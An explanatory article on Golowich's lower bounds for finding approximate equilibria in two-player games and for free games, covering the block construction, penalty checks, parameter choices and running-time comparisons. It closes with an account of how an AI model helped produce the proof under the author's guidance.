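Suppose the row player gains or loses 1 at each of h positions, depending on the sign it chooses there. If every sign vector were available, it could earn h. If the positions are instead split into t groups of h/t with random signs, gains and losses mostly cancel within each group, leaving a total of size about √(h/t). The row player can make this total positive by flipping all the group's signs if necessary. Across the t groups, it then earns about t√(h/t) = √(th), which is a fraction √(t/h) of h.

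Since h is about m/t, the shrinking factor ρ is of order t/√m. The row player represents a node's value x by an average sign of ρx, so every gain in the game is about t/√m times the corresponding gain in the original problem. The column player's gains shrink by the same factor because they depend on the row player's signs. Equal blocks of size t would give a factor of only t²/m, which for m = 10¹² and t = 100 is 10⁻⁸, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for t/√m.

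### Punishing invalid mixtures

Mixtures of V can also leave the small cube. In the four-position example, a row player who always plays (1, 1, 1, 1) has averages of 1. Dividing by the shrinking factor of ½ gives node values of 2, which would mean playing the first action with probability 1.5. The game needs extra actions that make such mixtures unprofitable.

Golowich calls the actions described so far primary and adds secondary actions, whose only purpose is to check the opponent.

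- **Oversized averages.** For each of the row player's t blocks, the column player names a position and a sign, or abstains. If the row player picks that block, the column player earns the row player's entry there times the named sign, minus ρ, and the row player loses the same amount. On average this is profitable only if the entry's average lies outside the range from −ρ to ρ.
- **Uneven use of the row player's blocks.** The column player assigns a sign to each of the t blocks and earns the sign of the chosen block minus the average of all t signs. This averages to zero if the row player spreads its probability evenly.
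- **Uneven use of the column player's blocks.** The row player makes the same kind of bet on the column player's h blocks. Allowing every combination of signs would require $2^h$ actions, so the row player uses a copy of V instead.

The last check is weaker than the others by a factor of ρ. It is still strong enough because the row player's signs average to numbers of about size ρ, so uneven play by the column player also affects the main game by only about ρ.

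In a high-stakes matching game, the row player wins 10 million if both players choose primary actions or both choose secondary actions, and loses 10 million otherwise. The column player's payoffs are the opposite. This makes each player choose primary actions between a quarter and three quarters of the time in any approximate equilibrium with a small enough error.

Suppose the row player's averages exceed ρ by a total of g, weighted by how often it uses each block. The column player can win g with its secondary actions, so in an approximate equilibrium it wins nearly that much from them, and the row player loses the same amount. The row player could remove this loss by trimming its averages back into the small cube, which would change its payoff in the main game by at most a constant times g. Golowich makes the penalties 10 million times as large relative to the main game, which outweighs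 that constant. Trimming is therefore profitable unless g is tiny, and the proof bounds g by about 0.02ε.

After trimming, the mixtures give valid vectors x and y. Any remaining gain in the original problem is scaled by ρ in the game, so the error of x and y is at most a constant times ε/ρ, which is of order ε√m/t.

### Choosing t and m

To keep that error below the constant at which the original problem is hard, t must be about ε√m. The largest set of actions belongs to the first check, where the column player chooses one of 2h + 1 options for each of t blocks. This makes about $(2h+1)^t$ actions, so log n is of order t log m. Substituting t gives

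$$m \approx \frac{(\log n)^2}{\varepsilon^2\,(\log m)^2}, \qquad 2^m \approx n^{(\log n)/(\varepsilon^2(\log m)^2)} .$$

The exponent has the required 1/ε². The extra factor (log m)² is small enough for the theorem's c to absorb, along with the polylogarithmic factors in ETH for PPAD.

For m = 10¹² and ε = 10⁻⁴, with other constants set to 1, the two constructions compare as follows.

| | Equal blocks | Unequal blocks |
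|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a row player's block | 10,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Nodes in a column player's block | 10,000 | 100 |
| Factor by which gains shrink | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Bits needed to name an action | about 10,000 | about 3,400 |

The advantage grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 and the same m, the logarithm would still outweigh it.

Smaller errors also make the lower bound less dependent on the exact strength of the assumption. Suppose End-of-the-Line takes only $2^{m^\alpha}$ steps for some α below 1. Since m is about ((log n)/ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, the game takes about

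$$2^{((\log n)/\varepsilon)^{2\alpha}}$$

steps. Ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm required α above 1/2 at a constant error, but at ε = 1/log n any α above 1/4 is enough. The cryptographic example from earlier, where α was 1/3, then gives a lower bound of about $n^{(\log n)^{1/3}}$. At $n^{-1/4}$, any positive α rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

### One block for a whole side

When ε is as small as a fixed power of 1/n, the formula for t gives a constant, and the $h^4$ patterns in V are too many, because a game with m nodes per side would need at least $m^4$ actions. Golowich therefore sets t = 1 and uses only the rows of a Hadamard matrix and their negatives.

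The row player now has a single block containing all its nodes, and each primary action assigns a sign to every node. The column player picks one node and a sign for it. For h = 4, the row player has 8 primary and 8 secondary actions. The column player has 8 primary actions, 9 for checking the size of the averages, and 3 that have no effect when there is only one block. In general, the row player has 4h actions and the column player has 4h + 4, so a problem with a million nodes per side becomes a game with about four million actions per player.

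This game is hard at an error of order 1/√m, which is also of order 1/√n. Birthday repetition with single nodes as blocks would also make the number of actions proportional to m, but it would shrink the gains to order 1/m.

The proof gives very poor constants. Even if the polymatrix game were hard with ε = δ = 0.1, which is far more than anyone has proved, the proof would show hardness for the two-player game only at an error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶/√m. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem concerns how the time grows. An error that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n eventually exceeds any constant multiple of 1/√n.

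### Running times at different errors

The table compares the search with the lower bounds, omitting constants in the search times and lower-order factors in the exponents of the lower bounds. The last column gives the exponent of 2 in the search time for n = 2²⁰ (about a million actions), with all constants set to 1.

| Error ε | Search over short lists | Lower bound, equal blocks | Best lower bound | Search exponent at n = 2²⁰ |
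|---|---|---|---|---|
| small constant | $2^{(\log n)^2}$ | $2^{(\log n)^2}$ | $2^{(\log n)^2}$ | 400 |
| 1/log n | $2^{(\log n)^4}$ | $2^{(\log n)^3}$ | $2^{(\log n)^4}$ | 160,000 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | $2^{\sqrt n\,(\log n)^2}$ | $2^{n^{1/4}}$ | $2^{\sqrt n}$ | 410,000 |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | $2^{n(\log n)^2}$ | $2^{\sqrt n}$ | $2^{n}$ | 420 million |

In the last row, the search is no longer the best algorithm, because its lists would contain more than $n$ actions. The exact method that tests the corners of polytopes is faster, taking about $2.6^n$ steps, or $2^{1.4\text{ million}}$ for this game.

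The theorem covers errors slightly larger than $n^{-1/2}$, but not $n^{-1/2}$ itself. Finding an equilibrium with a smaller error is at least as hard, so under ETH for PPAD, any error of $n^{-1/2}$ or less also requires about $2^n$ steps, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. About $2.6^n$ steps are enough to find an exact equilibrium, so reducing the error below $n^{-1/2}$ makes the problem at most slightly harder, and the range naturally ends there. The construction has the same limit, because it needs $m$ actions per player and $m$ is about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

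### Subexponential time and PPAD-completeness

At an error of $n^{-1/4}$ the problem is PPAD-complete, yet the search solves it in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is compatible with ETH for PPAD because a polynomial-time reduction may turn an End-of-the-Line instance of size $m$ into a game with $n = m^2$ actions, on which the search takes about $2^m$ steps.

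The earlier padding used far more actions than necessary, n¹²⁰ for an error of $N^{-0.1}$. Golowich's game with t = 1 has about 4m actions and is hard at an error of order 1/√m. We can pad it with copies of existing actions, which leaves regret unchanged. About m⁵ actions are then enough for an error of $N^{-0.1}$, and in general about $m^{1/(2c)}$ are enough for $N^{-c}$, for any c below 1/2. If ETH for PPAD is true, no polynomial-time reduction can do much better, because the search would solve a noticeably smaller game in far fewer than $2^m$ steps.

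Some NP-complete problems behave in the same way. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem of finding a cycle through every vertex of a planar graph, which is a graph that can be drawn without crossing edges. The reduction from satisfiability squares the size of the instance, so it rules out only algorithms whose running time has an exponent noticeably below √n.

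### Free games and the ordinary hypothesis

Golowich's method also applies to free games, in which a referee sends independent random questions to two cooperating players, who can't communicate and try to give answers that the referee accepts. The task is to estimate their best winning probability to within ε. Scott Aaronson, Russell Impagliazzo and Dana Moshkovitz had given an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order (log N)/ε², where N is the size of the referee's table, and a lower bound with an exponent of order (log N)/ε. Golowich raised the lower bound to match the algorithm for errors that tend to zero but stay above $2^{-\beta\sqrt{\log N}}$, where β is a small positive constant.

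The players of a free game have a common goal, so one can't punish the other for an invalid mixture. The referee instead includes random-looking signs in the row player's question and multiplies that player's answer by them. An answer chosen to exploit the vectors outside the small cube then gains little on average.

This second theorem assumes the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which is now known to be false, but its conclusion also holds under a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which the new algorithms don't contradict. It states that, for any constant c > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in $2^{L^{1-c}}$ steps. Golowich's proof turns a fast algorithm for free games into one that this hypothesis rules out.

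The theorem about equilibria would also hold under the weaker assumption that End-of-the-Line takes more than $2^{m^{1-c}}$ steps for every constant c > 0.

### How an AI model found the proof

Golowich generated the results with GPT-5.6-sol ultra, an OpenAI model, and describes the process in the paper. Golowich first asked the model either to prove that the sampling search is optimal or to find a faster algorithm. After some encouragement, the model proved a lower bound of about $2^{1/\varepsilon^{4/3}}$ for an error that shrinks like a power of 1/n. Golowich then asked for $2^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, and the model improved the bound.

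Golowich next told the model to use birthday repetition, which gave nearly the right exponent at an error of about 1/log n. Golowich then asked it to generalize the proof to every error in the theorem's range, and finally to apply the same ideas to free games.

The prompts required some knowledge of the field, but Golowich calls that knowledge "quite shallow" and doubts that it would hold back future models. The model's first proof was very hard to read, and Golowich had to understand the argument to do the substantial editing that made it readable. Golowich describes the human role as "cheerleader" and "cleaner".
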